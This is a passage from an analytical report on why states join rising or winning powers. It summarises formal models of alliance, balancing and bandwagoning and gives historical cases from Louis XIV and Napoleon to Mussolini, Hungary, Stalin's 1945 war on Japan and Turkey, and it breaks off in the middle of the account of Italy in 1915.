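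A leader sometimes does better by refusing a follower. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) works through a small network of agents that help or harm one another, and scores each agent's power. One agent considers cooperating with its main rival, but this would lower the rival's score, so the rival would probably refuse. The first agent's best option is an alliance with a third agent, which also gains from it. The example illustrates that bandwagoning requires both parties to be willing, but one small example can't establish how often one of them would do better by refusing.

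### Promises made before victory

The early joiner fights now and collects its spoils after the war, when the leader no longer needs its army. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) observe in *Causes of War* that peace treaties are vulnerable to opportunism when no one can enforce them. The leader's promise of spoils is vulnerable for the same reason.

Even a modest doubt about whether the leader will deliver can prevent a bargain. Suppose the follower in the first example thinks that a victorious leader has one chance in four of withholding the promised reward. Joining late is now worth 1.1 instead of 2. The follower will join early only for an offer above 21.6, but the leader can offer at most 20, so the bargain fails even if the leader intends to keep its word.

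Savic and Shirkey separate a leader's willingness to reward its followers from its ability to do so. A follower can judge willingness by whether the leader has kept similar promises. Ability depends heavily on what the leader offers. Leaders usually promise territory that belongs to someone else, so the follower gets nothing unless they win. Thailand, South Korea and the Philippines joined the American war effort in Vietnam largely in return for economic and military aid. They took less of a risk because they knew the aid would arrive whatever happened in the war.

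A leader can also recruit an ally by giving up its own land. The Ottoman Empire ceded the Maritsa enclave to Bulgaria to bring it into the First World War. Bulgaria was on the losing side but kept a small part of the enclave afterwards.

Giving an ally resources in advance can also benefit the leader. In *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (2024), two players each compete separately against a common rival, and one may give the other part of its budget before the contests begin. A transfer can leave both players better off for some combinations of budgets and prizes, but not for others. The giver can gain because a stronger ally can force the rival to move resources away from its contest with the giver.

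Payment in advance reverses the trust problem, because the follower can take the money and not fight. The transfer model largely avoids this, since the extra budget goes into a contest that the recipient is already fighting. A state that is still at peace can cheat more easily. A leader might therefore pay in instalments, or give arms that are useful only against the common enemy.

The difficulty of making binding promises also creates opponents, and Savic and Shirkey argue that all balancing results from it. If a rising state could bind itself never to use its gains against others, they would have no reason to spend resources opposing it. A leader whose promises no one believes therefore has to offer followers more and faces more resistance.

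### The danger from one's own ally

Besides worrying about whether the leader will win and reward it, a follower may fear that the leader will threaten it after winning. Waltz expected states to prefer the weaker coalition for this reason. *In the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1999) includes this fear in a three-state model. Powell studies alignment alongside two other responses to a threat, shifting resources into defence and seeking a compromise.

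One of the three states, the potential attacker, moves first. It can attack one of the others, both or neither. If it attacks only one, the third state decides whether to join the attacker, join the victim or wait. After the fighting, the survivors divide what is at stake, and each one's share depends on its strength relative to the other survivors. By joining the stronger side, the third state improves its odds of winning but weakens its position in that final bargain.

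An example with simpler rules than Powell's shows how these two effects compete. State A, with a strength of 50, attacks B, which has 30, and C, which has 20, must choose what to do. The stakes are worth 100. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. Allies who win divide everything in proportion to their strengths, while a lone winner absorbs the loser's strength before it bargains with C.

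If C joins A, it has a 0.7 chance of winning and then receives two sevenths of the total, so it expects 20. If it joins B, it has only a 0.5 chance but receives two fifths, so it again expects 20. If it waits, it faces a winner with a strength of 80 and keeps 20. C's better odds with A exactly make up for its smaller share, so all three choices are worth the same before C counts the cost of fighting, and that cost makes waiting its best choice.

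The baseline is a tie, so small changes in the assumptions determine what C does. The table shows C's expected gain under each change, again before subtracting any cost of fighting.

| Assumption | Join A | Join B | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The odds of winning depend on the square of each side's strength | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Whenever A wins, it leaves C with only a tenth of the total | 7 | 20 | 14 |
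| A lone winner gains no strength from the loser | 20 | 20 | 33 |

When larger numbers give a more than proportional advantage in battle, C joins the stronger side unless its losses from fighting exceed 4. When A is likely to be a harsh partner, C balances as long as its losses from fighting are below about 6. When the winner ends the war no stronger than it began, C has a strong incentive to let the other two fight.

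Powell finds no general tendency to balance. This is a problem for Waltz because Powell's model includes the fear on which Waltz's argument relies. In the model, the odds of victory or the losses from fighting can outweigh that fear.

The fear depends on the assumption that allies cannot commit in advance to a division of the gains. If A could guarantee C a fixed share, C would have much less reason to prefer a weaker partner. Having more than three states might have a similar effect, since A would have to consider how the others would react if it mistreated C. But the others might side with A, so their presence would not necessarily make C safer.

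### Thresholds for a growing power

Powell's third state takes the strengths of the other two as given. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, instead examines how other states respond as one state grows from weak to dominant. He measures that state's security by its probability of survival and argues that security rises, then falls, then rises again.

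Fiammenghi calls the point at which more power begins to reduce a state's security the "security threshold". Below it, more power makes the state safer, because it becomes a more useful ally and a harder target. Its rivals dislike this, but the threat is too small to justify the effort of organising a coalition. As the state keeps growing, its allies become safe enough from their enemies that they gain little from its extra power, while its control over them increases, so some leave. Neutral states start to worry that one side will win outright and force them to submit, so they join the opposition.

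If the state keeps growing anyway, it may reach a second point, the "absolute security threshold", beyond which no possible coalition could defeat it. Resistance is then useless, and its rivals accommodate it. Fiammenghi thinks the Macedonians and the Romans were this dominant. In this report's terms, this accommodation is mostly capitulation, and a state this strong does not need to share its gains.

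He also argues that counting states does not show which behaviour prevails. Many states bandwagoned with Napoleon, but Denmark and Saxony had little effect on French security, while Austria, Britain and Russia repeatedly endangered it. A majority of states may therefore join a leader whose position is getting worse.

The curve assumes that internal balancing is fairly ineffective. Fiammenghi points out that this follows from measuring power relative to that of other states and letting it rise steadily. If rivals can rearm in time, they push the leader's relative power back down, and it may never reach the second threshold. He concedes that a coalition would probably reduce the leader's relative power too, but says that the leader's resources are sometimes too great.

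The thresholds are also hard to locate in advance. Fiammenghi judges that France was most secure in 1739–40, and considers it both stronger and less safe in 1807. He judges Germany more secure under Bismarck in 1887 than in 1905 or 1908, when it was much stronger. These comparisons are plausible, but diplomacy and leadership had also changed between those dates. Someone who knew only how much power each country had could not have worked out where it stood on the curve.

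Fiammenghi considers whether a dominant state can avoid opposition by providing benefits to its opponents. If so, a leader might use spoils to get through the dangerous range between the two thresholds. That would fit Savic and Shirkey's expectation that leaders of moderate strength offer the most, since they still need help and others can still stop them.

### Choosing sides under a single superpower

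Güner, in *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of Balancing and Bandwagoning in Unipolar Systems*, starts with a superpower that already has more resources than all other states combined. Since no coalition of these states could match it, they can balance only internally. They want more resources, and they learn by imitation. A government compares its results with another state's and gradually adopts whichever policy does better, though it may make mistakes.

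Güner uses *V* for the resources available to a bandwagoning state, such as protection, aid and technology, and *a* for the disadvantages of following the superpower, which include lost freedom of action and a share of the superpower's military burdens. A balancing state can obtain *v* from its own efforts, which he assumes is always less than *V*. When two states that chose different policies compare results, the bandwagoning state has *V* − *a* and the balancing state has *v*. When both chose the same policy, each has half the amount for that policy.

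There are three outcomes:

- Every state bandwagons if (*V* − *a*)/2 is at least *v*.
- Every state balances if *V* − *a* is no more than *v*/2.
- Between these limits, some states bandwagon and others balance.

Suppose *V* is 10 and *v* is 4. If following subtracts 1 from a state's payoff, all states eventually bandwagon. If it subtracts 4, about 80% do, and if it subtracts 8.5, none do. The superpower can therefore change how many followers it has by asking more or less of them, without changing what it gives them.

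A superpower that imposes almost no costs never faces universal balancing, but some states may still balance if they can do well on their own. A superpower that threatens others and exploits its position can still have followers if a few states find the terms profitable. The model is close to bandwagoning for profit because Güner's states want only to increase their resources. It includes Waltz's warning about depending on a stronger power only as part of *a*, so for readers who think that states put survival first, it assumes away much of the dispute.

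In one variation, Güner divides the states into two types, for instance by their history with the superpower. The payoffs are the same for both. When *a* is in the middle range, all states of one type end up bandwagoning and all states of the other end up balancing. The type that starts with more bandwagoning states is the one that ends up bandwagoning, so an early difference between the types can become permanent.

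In another variation, states are more likely to compare themselves with others that have made the same choice. This can extend the range in which every state bandwagons. With *V* at 1, *v* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.6, random comparisons leave the states divided, but all of them bandwagon if they restrict at least two thirds of their comparisons to states that have made the same choice. If *a* rises to 0.7, no amount of selective comparison makes them all bandwagon.

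The mixed outcome comes from the rule that halves the payoff when two states choose the same policy, which makes each policy less rewarding as it becomes more common. This is reasonable for followers competing for limited aid, but harder to justify for balancing states, which draw on their own resources and should not lose half their gains because another country is also rearming.

If the benefits of following rose with the number of followers, each new member would make joining more attractive. Imitation could then lead to either universal bandwagoning or universal balancing, and both could be stable under the same costs and benefits. The outcome would depend on how many states had joined at the start. This is closer to Schweller's picture of a ball rolling downhill, and it would give a superpower a strong reason to reward its first followers generously and later ones very little.

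## Case histories of states that followed an expanding power

Historians have to infer a government's motive for following an expanding power from what the government did and said, whereas formal modelers assume a motive and work out the behavior that follows. The best evidence usually dates from before the decision, such as an offer the government was considering or a threat its ministers were discussing. What the government later received is weaker evidence, because the expanding power may reward a state that joined out of fear and cheat one that joined for profit.

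### Louis XIV buys off his opponents

In 1668 England, Sweden and the Dutch Republic formed the Triple Alliance to limit French conquests in the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium. Four years later, England and Sweden sided with France in a war against the Dutch.

Charles II of England changed sides by the secret Treaty of Dover in June 1670. According to Schweller, Louis XIV promised him £225,000 a year and land around the Scheldt estuary for joining an attack on the Dutch in 1672. Charles also promised to declare himself a Catholic, for a separate payment. He had little to fear from France. The Dutch were England's main commercial rivals, and in 1667 they had burned English warships in the Medway. Charles was also short of money and disliked asking Parliament for it, so a French subsidy offered him some independence at home. Deborah Larson, whose work Vasquez cites against realism,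 found that some rulers join a strong power to protect their position at home. Charles was in no danger of losing his throne, but he partly shared this motive.

The English fleet failed to win control of the sea, Parliament would not pay for more fighting, and Charles made a separate peace in February 1674. The Dutch paid him an indemnity and returned New York, which they had recaptured the year before, but England got nothing on the Scheldt.

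Sweden joined France in April 1672. The Swedish regents needed money to maintain their army in Germany, and Louis XIV wanted that army to discourage German princes from helping the Dutch. The Swedes invaded Brandenburg at the end of 1674, lost the battle of Fehrbellin the next summer, and then lost most of their German possessions. Louis made Sweden's enemies return nearly all of this land in 1679.

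Between 1670 and 1672 Louis also offered subsidies to many German princes, including the rulers of Bavaria, Saxony, the Palatinate, Cologne and Münster. Cologne and Münster joined the attack on the Dutch and made peace in 1674, while Bavaria stayed out of the fighting. The Austrian emperor, Leopold I, had agreed in 1668 to divide the Spanish empire with Louis when its sickly king died. He promised in 1671 to stay neutral, but by 1673 he was fighting on the Dutch side. The Spanish king lived until 1700, and the partition never took place.

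Schweller thinks France became dominant in these years largely by promising rewards. The promises did isolate the Dutch when the war began, but within two years most of the paid allies had left, and Louis XIV was fighting Austria and Spain as well. He still obtained good terms in the peace of 1678–79, probably more because of his own army than his followers. A statesman of the time concluded that no prince would now find "security or profit" without French friendship, which suggests that contemporaries did not separate the two motives.

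### Napoleon's German allies

In the summer of 1805 Austria was preparing for war with France, and both sides wanted the Bavarian army. The Bavarians had good reason to fear Austria, which had tried more than once in the previous thirty years to acquire their country. Napoleon had more to offer, and in a treaty that August he pledged to use every opportunity to increase "the power and splendour of the House of Bavaria". Bavaria promised him 20,000 troops. The Austrians invaded Bavaria about two weeks later.

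Bavaria did very well out of its alliance with Napoleon. After he defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz in December 1805, Bavaria received the Tyrol and its elector became a king. In return it had to send troops to Napoleon's later wars, and most of the Bavarians who marched into Russia in 1812 never came home. Bavaria changed sides in October 1813, early enough to keep its crown and much of its new land, although it gave the Tyrol back.

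Bavaria's choice looks like bandwagoning for profit, but Walt could call it balancing because Austria was the more immediate danger. It is also unclear whether Bavaria joined the stronger side, since Austria, Russia and Britain together had more resources than France, and few people expected them to lose so quickly.

Baden also joined France in 1805. Its treaty cited the danger that war posed to the independence of the German states as the reason for the alliance. The historian R.B. Mowat, whom Schweller follows, dismissed this explanation and argued that the real reason was the territory Baden had gained with French help in 1802–03. This is plausible, since those gains gave Baden reason to expect more. However, Baden lay just across the Rhine from France, on the route of an army marching toward Austria, and refusing Napoleon would have been dangerous. Württemberg did not sign until October,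 when French troops were already in the country.

In July 1806 Napoleon organised his German allies into the Confederation of the Rhine. He enlarged Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg and Hesse-Darmstadt at the expense of their smallest neighbours, and the members had to provide soldiers for his wars. Schweller says that these middle-sized states joined willingly. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, thinks instead that Austria's defeat brought them under French control and forced their rulers to collaborate. His timing is wrong for Bavaria, which signed its alliance treaty with France more than three months before Austerlitz. But he is right that cooperation became compulsory. By 1812 no member could safely have refused Napoleon's demands for men.

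### Alexander at Tilsit

In June 1807 Napoleon defeated the Russian army so badly at Friedland that Tsar Alexander I asked for peace. The two emperors met at Tilsit, where Napoleon proposed an alliance. According to Schweller, Napoleon offered Alexander a Russian frontier on the Vistula, control of Finland and European Turkey, and further conquests in Asia. Alexander was to stop trading with Britain, press Denmark and Sweden to do the same, and send his navy to help capture Gibraltar. He accepted quickly, telling Napoleon, "I will be your second against England."

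Whiteneck denies that this was bandwagoning. In his view, Alexander accepted a humiliating peace to save his army and to keep Russia from revolt or collapse. That explains why he stopped fighting, but he did much more than make peace. Russia invaded Sweden in 1808 and the following year took Finland, which it kept after Napoleon's fall. Fear of France and the prospect of gain both gave Alexander reason to accept the alliance, so we cannot infer from his acceptance which mattered more.

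The other promises were worth less. Russia received the district of Białystok instead of a frontier on the Vistula, and Napoleon created the Duchy of Warsaw on its border, which Alexander saw as a step toward restoring Poland. When Napoleon fought Austria in 1809, Alexander passed up the chance to act as the balancing power between them. Schweller regards this as proof of his loyalty, but the army Alexander sent against Austria hardly fought. The ban on British trade hurt Russian exporters, and Alexander loosened it at the end of 1810, eighteen months before Napoleon invaded Russia.

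Prussia wanted a similar bargain but didn't get one. In early 1806 it had accepted Hanover from Napoleon, then learned that he was offering it back to Britain, which helped push Prussia into a disastrous war with him. At Tilsit, Prussia's foreign minister, Karl von Hardenberg, proposed that Prussia join France and Russia in fighting Britain and redrawing the map of Europe. Napoleon refused, took land containing nearly half of Prussia's people, and left French garrisons in the rest until it paid an indemnity of no fixed amount.

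### Why the states of 1813 finally combined

Schweller concludes that the coalition that beat Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked allies and neutrals. Spain had fought beside France for most of the decade before Napoleon removed its king in 1808. Prussia and Austria supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812, then joined the war against him in 1813. The historian Paul Schroeder, whom Vasquez quotes, likewise writes that those who fought back "resisted because France kept on attacking them."

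Spain fits this argument best. Austria fits it less well, because it started the war of 1809 itself, after repeated defeats. We can't know whether a more generous Napoleon could have kept his followers after losing his army in Russia.

In *Balancing, Stability, and War*, Rosecrance and Lo (1996) argue that Napoleonic France threatened the international system at least as much as the Soviet Union did, yet other states did not balance against Napoleon until 1813–15. They reject the usual explanation, that two great powers dominated the Cold War while several competed in Napoleon's time, because they think power was not concentrated in two states in either period.

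Their explanation, as Whiteneck summarises it, is that Napoleon combined threats with rewards for states that stayed out of coalitions. Each French victory made the threats more believable, and accepting a reward became a tolerable way to escape them. Whiteneck replies that Austria, Prussia and Russia had mostly given up only after fighting and losing. In his view, whether they fought again depended on whether Britain offered money and troops as well as promises.

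He illustrates this with two simple games. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's rank for a continental state such as Austria and the second is its rank for France, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| British role | Continental state's choice | France offers a reward | France threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No active leadership | Stay out | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| No active leadership | Join the coalition | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
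| Active leadership | Stay out | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Active leadership | Join the coalition | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |

France does better by threatening the other state, whatever that state does. If Britain is not leading the coalition against France, the threatened state prefers staying out (ranked 2, where higher is better) to joining (ranked 1). If Britain actively leads, joining rises to 4 and staying out falls to 1, so the same threat leads the state to oppose France.

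Whiteneck assigns these rankings himself, so the games restate his argument rather than test it. They also support Schweller more than Whiteneck seems to notice. Even with Britain leading, a state that France rewards prefers to stay out, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2. France would also prefer this to facing a coalition. But once the state has decided to stay out, France does even better by threatening it. If Napoleon could have committed himself to keep rewarding neutrals, he might have faced fewer enemies.

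Whiteneck makes historical mistakes of his own, such as saying that Prussia declared war on France in 1809, when it stayed out. Still, his main objection is a good one. Austria looks like a state making terms with the stronger side if we start only after Austerlitz, but if we start in 1792, we see it go back to war with France again and again.

### Mussolini's wait for a winner

Italy had once opposed German expansion. In 1934, when Austrian Nazis murdered their country's chancellor, Mussolini sent troops to the border to discourage a German takeover. He moved closer to Germany after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, because Britain and France supported sanctions against Italy and Hitler did not. Mussolini wanted Italy to dominate the Mediterranean, where Britain and France were obstacles, so Germany gave up very little when Hitler assured him in 1936 that changes there should favour Italy.

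Schweller says that Mussolini expected more appreciation and freedom as Hitler's partner than he would have with Britain and France. He also cites the historian Alan Cassels, who thought that fascists worshipped strength and that a fascist foreign policy meant siding with the strongest power. These motives explain Mussolini's choice of side better than his timing. In May 1939 he signed the Pact of Steel, which obliged Italy to fight beside Germany, but he told Hitler that Italy needed several more years of peace. In late August, with war about to begin, he asked for more supplies than Germany could deliver, and then stayed out.

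Historians disagree about why Mussolini waited to enter the war. Renzo De Felice, his Italian biographer, portrayed him as trying to stay between Germany and the Western powers so that he could bargain with both. On this reading, Italy's entry into the war was a late decision that depended on the French collapse. MacGregor Knox, in *Mussolini Unleashed* (1982), argued that Mussolini had long wanted a war of conquest, partly because victory would let him overpower the monarchy and the conservative elite at home. In Knox's account, Italy's military weakness and the reluctance of the king and the generals held him back.

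A secret memorandum that Mussolini wrote on 31 March 1940 supports Knox's view. In it he told the king and the military chiefs that Italy could not stay neutral for the whole war without ceasing to be a great power. He proposed a war "parallel" to Germany's, fought for Italian aims, with free access to the oceans as the main goal. He wrote this almost six weeks before Germany attacked France, so his desire for gains did not begin with the German victories. But the memorandum did not set a date for entering the war, and the victories determined the timing. Mussolini also feared that if Germany won without him, Hitler might punish Italy for having stayed out in 1939.

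Italy declared war on France and Britain on 10 June 1940. Its army attacked in the Alps eleven days later but gained very little ground, and more than 600 of its soldiers were killed. Mussolini had hoped for Nice, Corsica and Tunisia. Hitler wanted a mild armistice to keep the French fleet and colonies from going over to Britain. So Italy received only a narrow strip of borderland that included the town of Menton.

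Waltz thought that states are safer on the weaker side. Schweller replies that Italy's fate doesn't support this claim, since Italy was crushed only after American entry into the war had put it on the weaker side. But Mussolini had lost his independence well before then, as Waltz would have expected. By the spring of 1941, while Germany was still winning, he needed German troops to rescue his campaigns in Greece and North Africa. When Italy made peace with the Allies in 1943, the Germans occupied most of the country.

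### Hungary's gains from Czechoslovakia

Hungary lost about two thirds of its territory after the First World War, and every Hungarian government since then had wanted at least some of it back. In August 1938 Hitler offered Hungary's leaders a large share of Czechoslovakia if they would join him in attacking it. They refused because their army was weak and they feared a war with Czechoslovakia's allies. Hitler complained that anyone who wanted a share of the gains had to help win them.

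Hungary still gained some of the Czechoslovak territory it wanted. After the Munich agreement in September 1938, Germany and Italy arbitrated its claims and in November awarded it a broad strip of southern Slovakia and Ruthenia. When Germany broke up the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Hitler let Hungary occupy what remained of Ruthenia. Schweller describes this as a deliberate attempt to win Hungarian favour. Hungary joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact in February 1939 and left the League of Nations in April.

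Hungary at first gave little in return for its territorial gains, and it did not always do what Germany wanted. In September 1939 it refused to let German troops cross its territory to attack Poland, and it took in Polish refugees. Its obligations grew as it received more land. In August 1940 Germany and Italy awarded it northern Transylvania, then part of Romania, and in November it joined their alliance with Japan.

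In late March 1941 Hitler demanded Hungarian help against Yugoslavia and offered Yugoslav land in return. Hungary had signed a treaty of friendship with Yugoslavia the previous December. The prime minister, Pál Teleki, feared a break with Britain and was ashamed of betraying the treaty, but he could not stop the operation and killed himself. Hungary joined the invasion and took its share of the land. Greed and fear are hard to separate by this point, since refusing might have brought a German occupation and the loss of everything Hungary had gained. In June Hungary joined the war against the Soviet Union.

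Hungary's alliance with Germany ended in disaster. The Soviets destroyed a Hungarian army on the Don in early 1943, and Germany occupied Hungary in 1944 to stop it from changing sides. The peace treaty of 1947 restored the borders of 1920, apart from a few villages that Hungary lost to Czechoslovakia. Hungary had held the territory it took from Czechoslovakia for only about six years.

### Poland and Těšín

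Poland profited from the same crisis without becoming Germany's ally. It claimed part of Těšín, a coal and steel district with many Polish inhabitants, which Czechoslovakia had seized in 1919 and kept in the settlement of 1920. On 30 September 1938, the day of the Munich agreement, Poland demanded the area and threatened force. The Czechoslovak government gave in the next day, and Polish troops marched in on 2 October.

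The Poles wanted the land back, resented a conference at which four great powers had settled the region's borders without them, and worried that Germany would take the railway junction of Bohumín if they did not. Germany had not recruited them, but its threats against Czechoslovakia made the occupation possible. The case is an example of predatory buck-passing, since Germany did most of the coercion.

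Poland was in far more danger than Hungary. Within a month of the Munich Agreement, Germany demanded Danzig and a road across Polish territory, and suggested that Poland join the Anti-Comintern Pact. Poland refused, and in March 1939 it accepted a British guarantee. By then the destruction of Czechoslovakia had opened Poland's southern border to German troops, some of whom invaded from Slovakia in September. Germany took Těšín from Poland, and Czechoslovakia recovered it after the war.

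Schweller lists Poland among the states that made pacts with Hitler because of Germany's growing military power. But Poland signed its non-aggression pact in January 1934, when German rearmament was at an early stage, so this explanation fits Poland poorly. A single label doesn't fit Poland well either, because it took Těšín from Czechoslovakia as spoils in 1938 and balanced against Germany six months later. Polish leaders were already worried about German expansion when they took Těšín, so it is too simple to say that Poland pursued gain until the threat became serious.

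Savic and Shirkey describe the region's smaller states as following a disastrous mixture of hiding and bandwagoning. Poland took Czechoslovak land but got almost no protection from it. Hungary's much larger gains tied it to the losing side.

### How typical these followers were

*Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*, Schroeder's broader survey of European politics from 1648 to 1945, appeared in the same 1994 journal issue as Schweller's article. Schroeder concluded that most states did not respond to serious threats by balancing. Many hid or joined the stronger side. Others tried to "transcend" the conflict by settling it through law or a wider agreement instead of a contest of strength. For example, when Austria and Prussia were at odds over Germany in 1785, some of the smallest German states appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own, because they could not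 have stopped either power by force.

Some of Schroeder's cases support Schweller directly. After Peter the Great defeated Sweden, smaller powers joined Russia mainly to get a share of the Swedish empire. Even William III of England, remembered as Louis XIV's great opponent, negotiated with him to divide the Spanish inheritance. But other states hid rather than joining anyone for gain, so Schroeder's cases are stronger evidence against the view that states usually balance than for the view that they usually follow for profit.

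*History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995) contains a reply to Schroeder's survey by two political scientists, along with his response. The Elmans accepted that the rarity of balancing was a problem for Waltz's theory but denied that it weakened realism in general. They argued that the states in Schroeder's account were still responding rationally to outside dangers and opportunities, and that joining a conqueror for territory could be one such response. Schroeder denied that his evidence supported their position.

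The Elmans also noted that, in his account of the Second World War, states that had followed Germany changed course as Germany's fortunes changed. This does not reveal their motives, because a follower will leave a losing leader whether it joined for spoils or out of fear. A government's choice is better evidence of its motives when fear and the prospect of gain favor different choices, as they did for Hungary in August 1938. Hungary badly wanted Slovakia but turned down the offer when accepting meant an early war.

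Schweller's article does not discuss that refusal and gives little attention to others like it. The Elector of Brandenburg had made a secret agreement with Louis XIV in 1670 but sided with the Dutch in 1672, when they were close to collapse. In March 1941 the Yugoslav government joined Germany's alliance after Hitler offered the prospect of gaining the Greek port of Salonika. Army officers overthrew the government two days later, and Germany invaded within two weeks.

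## Case histories of joining when a war is nearly decided

A government that waits to join a war until it is almost over can pick the winner with more confidence and leave most of the fighting to others. Schweller says that most major wars have ended with states piling on in this way, whether for spoils or from fear of the winners.

Several of the states Schweller cites joined the winning side long before the war was decided. Portugal and Savoy left Louis XIV in 1703, but the War of the Spanish Succession lasted another ten years. Japan entered the First World War in August 1914, within a month of its start. A government has to guess how close the end is. The Soviet Union and Turkey guessed correctly in 1945, while Italy in 1915 and Romania in 1916 guessed badly wrong.

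### The Soviet Union against Japan

At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Stalin promised Roosevelt and Churchill that he would attack Japan two or three months after Germany surrendered. Japan was clearly losing by then. But the United States had not yet tested an atomic bomb and expected to invade the Japanese home islands, and a Soviet attack would tie down the Japanese army in Manchuria. The agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Crimea (Yalta) Conference* (1945), set out what Stalin would receive:

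- The Soviet Union would regain southern Sakhalin, which Russia had lost to Japan in 1905, and would also get the Kuril Islands.
- It would lease Port Arthur in Manchuria as a naval base and have "preeminent interests" in the nearby commercial port of Dairen.
- It would run two Manchurian railways jointly with China.
- Outer Mongolia, a Soviet satellite that China still claimed, would keep its existing status.

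Everything except the islands came at the expense of China, an ally that had no representative at Yalta. The agreement therefore required the consent of the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, which Roosevelt promised to get.

Stalin explained his motives to the Chinese premier, T.V. Soong, in Moscow on 2 July. According to the Chinese notes in the University of Maryland's *Record of a Meeting between T.V. Soong and Stalin* (1945), he said he wanted all these things to strengthen his position against Japan and had no interest in profit. He expected Japan to recover from defeat, as Germany had within twenty years of the Treaty of Versailles. He also said that an enemy in Mongolia could cut the Trans-Siberian Railway, and that the Soviet Union was "closed up", with no secure outlet to the Pacific.

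Stalin had grounds to fear Japan. *Racing the Enemy* (Hasegawa, 2005) recounts how Japan attacked the Russian fleet in 1904 and sent troops into Siberia after the Russian Revolution. But Stalin was asking China, an ally, to give up control of its ports, so he had good reason to stress defence. In the same meeting he proposed splitting Dairen's profits equally with China and observed that income from ports was important. He also complained that the attack on Japan would be hard to explain to the Soviet public, since Japan was "making eyes at us" and keeping very quiet. Any danger he saw from Japan was years away. This fits Schweller's view that a state can join the stronger side without facing an immediate threat, and that it may want spoils partly for later protection.

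By July Stalin had to worry that the war would end before he could enter it. Hasegawa describes a race between Truman, who hoped to make Japan surrender before the Soviets attacked, and Stalin, who hoped to attack first. The Japanese government was asking Moscow to mediate, and Stalin kept its hopes alive to gain time. According to the US State Department record, he told Truman at the Potsdam conference that his forces would be ready by mid-August but that he first needed an agreement with China.

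The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and sent troops into Manchuria early the next day, breaking a neutrality pact that had eight months left to run. Stalin had promised to enter the war three months after the German surrender, and he did, so the date alone does not prove that Hiroshima hurried him. His decision to attack without waiting for an agreement with China is better evidence of haste.

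On 10 August Japan offered to surrender if it could keep its emperor. That evening, Stalin and Soong were still arguing over who would manage the railways. The Wilson Center's *Record of a Meeting Between T.V. Soong and Stalin* (1945) shows that Soong was anxious to sign before Japan surrendered, because afterwards the Chinese public would ask why he was making such concessions. Stalin could hold out because his army was already advancing through Manchuria. The treaty they signed on 14 August gave the Soviet Union thirty years' use of Port Arthur and a Soviet manager for the combined railway.

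Japan accepted the Allied terms the same day, but Stalin continued the offensive. Hasegawa points out that Stalin ordered the landings in the Kurils, and preparations for one on Hokkaido, Japan's main northern island, only after he learned that Japan was surrendering. Truman refused to let Soviet troops occupy part of Hokkaido. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's Late Entry Tips Balance in Pacific*, Stalin called off the Hokkaido landing on 22 August, a day before it was due to begin. Soviet troops finished occupying the Kurils on 5 September, three days after the formal surrender.

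The Moscow Times' *Historians Rethink Soviet Role in Japan Defeat* estimates that the campaign killed about 12,000 Soviet soldiers and 84,000 Japanese. In return the Soviet Union gained everything promised at Yalta and occupied Manchuria and northern Korea. It gave up its share of the railways in 1952 and left Port Arthur in 1955, but Russia still holds the islands.

Schweller calls such spoils unearned, which may be unfair to the Soviets. In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, Hasegawa (2007) argues that their attack did more than the Hiroshima bomb to make Japan surrender, because it ended Japanese hopes of Soviet mediation. The day after Hiroshima, the Japanese foreign minister was still urging his ambassador in Moscow to get an answer. Hasegawa also notes that Japan's Supreme War Council did not meet until 9 August, after the Soviet attack, but this is weak evidence, since he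 accepts that the prime minister had already ordered a meeting for that day. The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank think the bomb mattered more. Whoever is right, Japan was going to lose, though the Soviet attack may have changed when the war ended and on what terms.

Frank agrees with Hasegawa about Stalin's priorities. In a roundtable for ISSF, a forum on international security, he writes that Stalin would never have risked ending the war before his armies could secure what he had been promised at Yalta.

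### Turkey's place at the United Nations

Turkey signed an alliance with Britain and France in 1939 but stayed neutral. From early 1943, as Germany began to lose, Churchill pressed the Turks to enter the war. They feared German bombing, and Soviet power even more, and they wanted large quantities of arms first. The US State Department's 1998 report *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Turkey* quotes an American military forecast from August 1943 that Turkey would probably join once it could do so "at minimum cost", to have a voice in the peace settlement.

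In October 1943, Stalin wanted Turkey to enter the war at once. He argued that it could draw off ten German divisions, but that nobody would need its help by 1944. Turkey stayed out, and in February 1944 Britain and the United States stopped sending it military supplies. Meanwhile, Turkey profited from neutrality. It sold Germany chromite, an ore needed for making hard steel, until April 1944, and its foreign exchange holdings rose from $37 million to $292 million during the war.

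At Yalta, Stalin complained that some countries had "wavered and speculated on being the winning side". The three leaders agreed to invite to the founding conference of the United Nations only those countries that had declared war by 1 March 1945. The British ambassador delivered this news in Ankara on 20 February. Three days later, all 401 members present in the Turkish parliament voted for war on Germany and Japan, as Aybay recounts in *Turkey's Declaration of War on Japan*. Turkey had already interned about fifteen Japanese diplomats and consular staff in Istanbul, but Turkey and Japan never fired a shot at each other.

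TIME reported that seats at the conference "sold like hot cakes". Egypt and several South American countries also met the deadline. Joining this late could still be dangerous. A gunman killed Egypt's prime minister, Ahmad Mahir, in parliament just after he had read out the declaration of war.

Turkey's two possible motives are hard to separate, because the rule that admitted countries that declared war also shut out the rest. Turkish leaders had particular reason to fear being shut out. Britain had warned them a year earlier that it might not support them if the Soviet Union made demands over the Dardanelles, the straits that link the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. Joining the war gave Turkey a seat but didn't protect it from those demands, and in June 1945 the Soviets asked for bases on the straits and territory in eastern Turkey.

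### Italy in 1915

Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it declared itself neutral in August 1914 and bargained with both sides. The Austrians, under German pressure, offered the Italian-speaking Trentino and some land farther east if Italy stayed out. The Allies could offer much more because the land wasn't theirs. In the secret Treaty of London, signed on 26 April 1915, they promised Italy:

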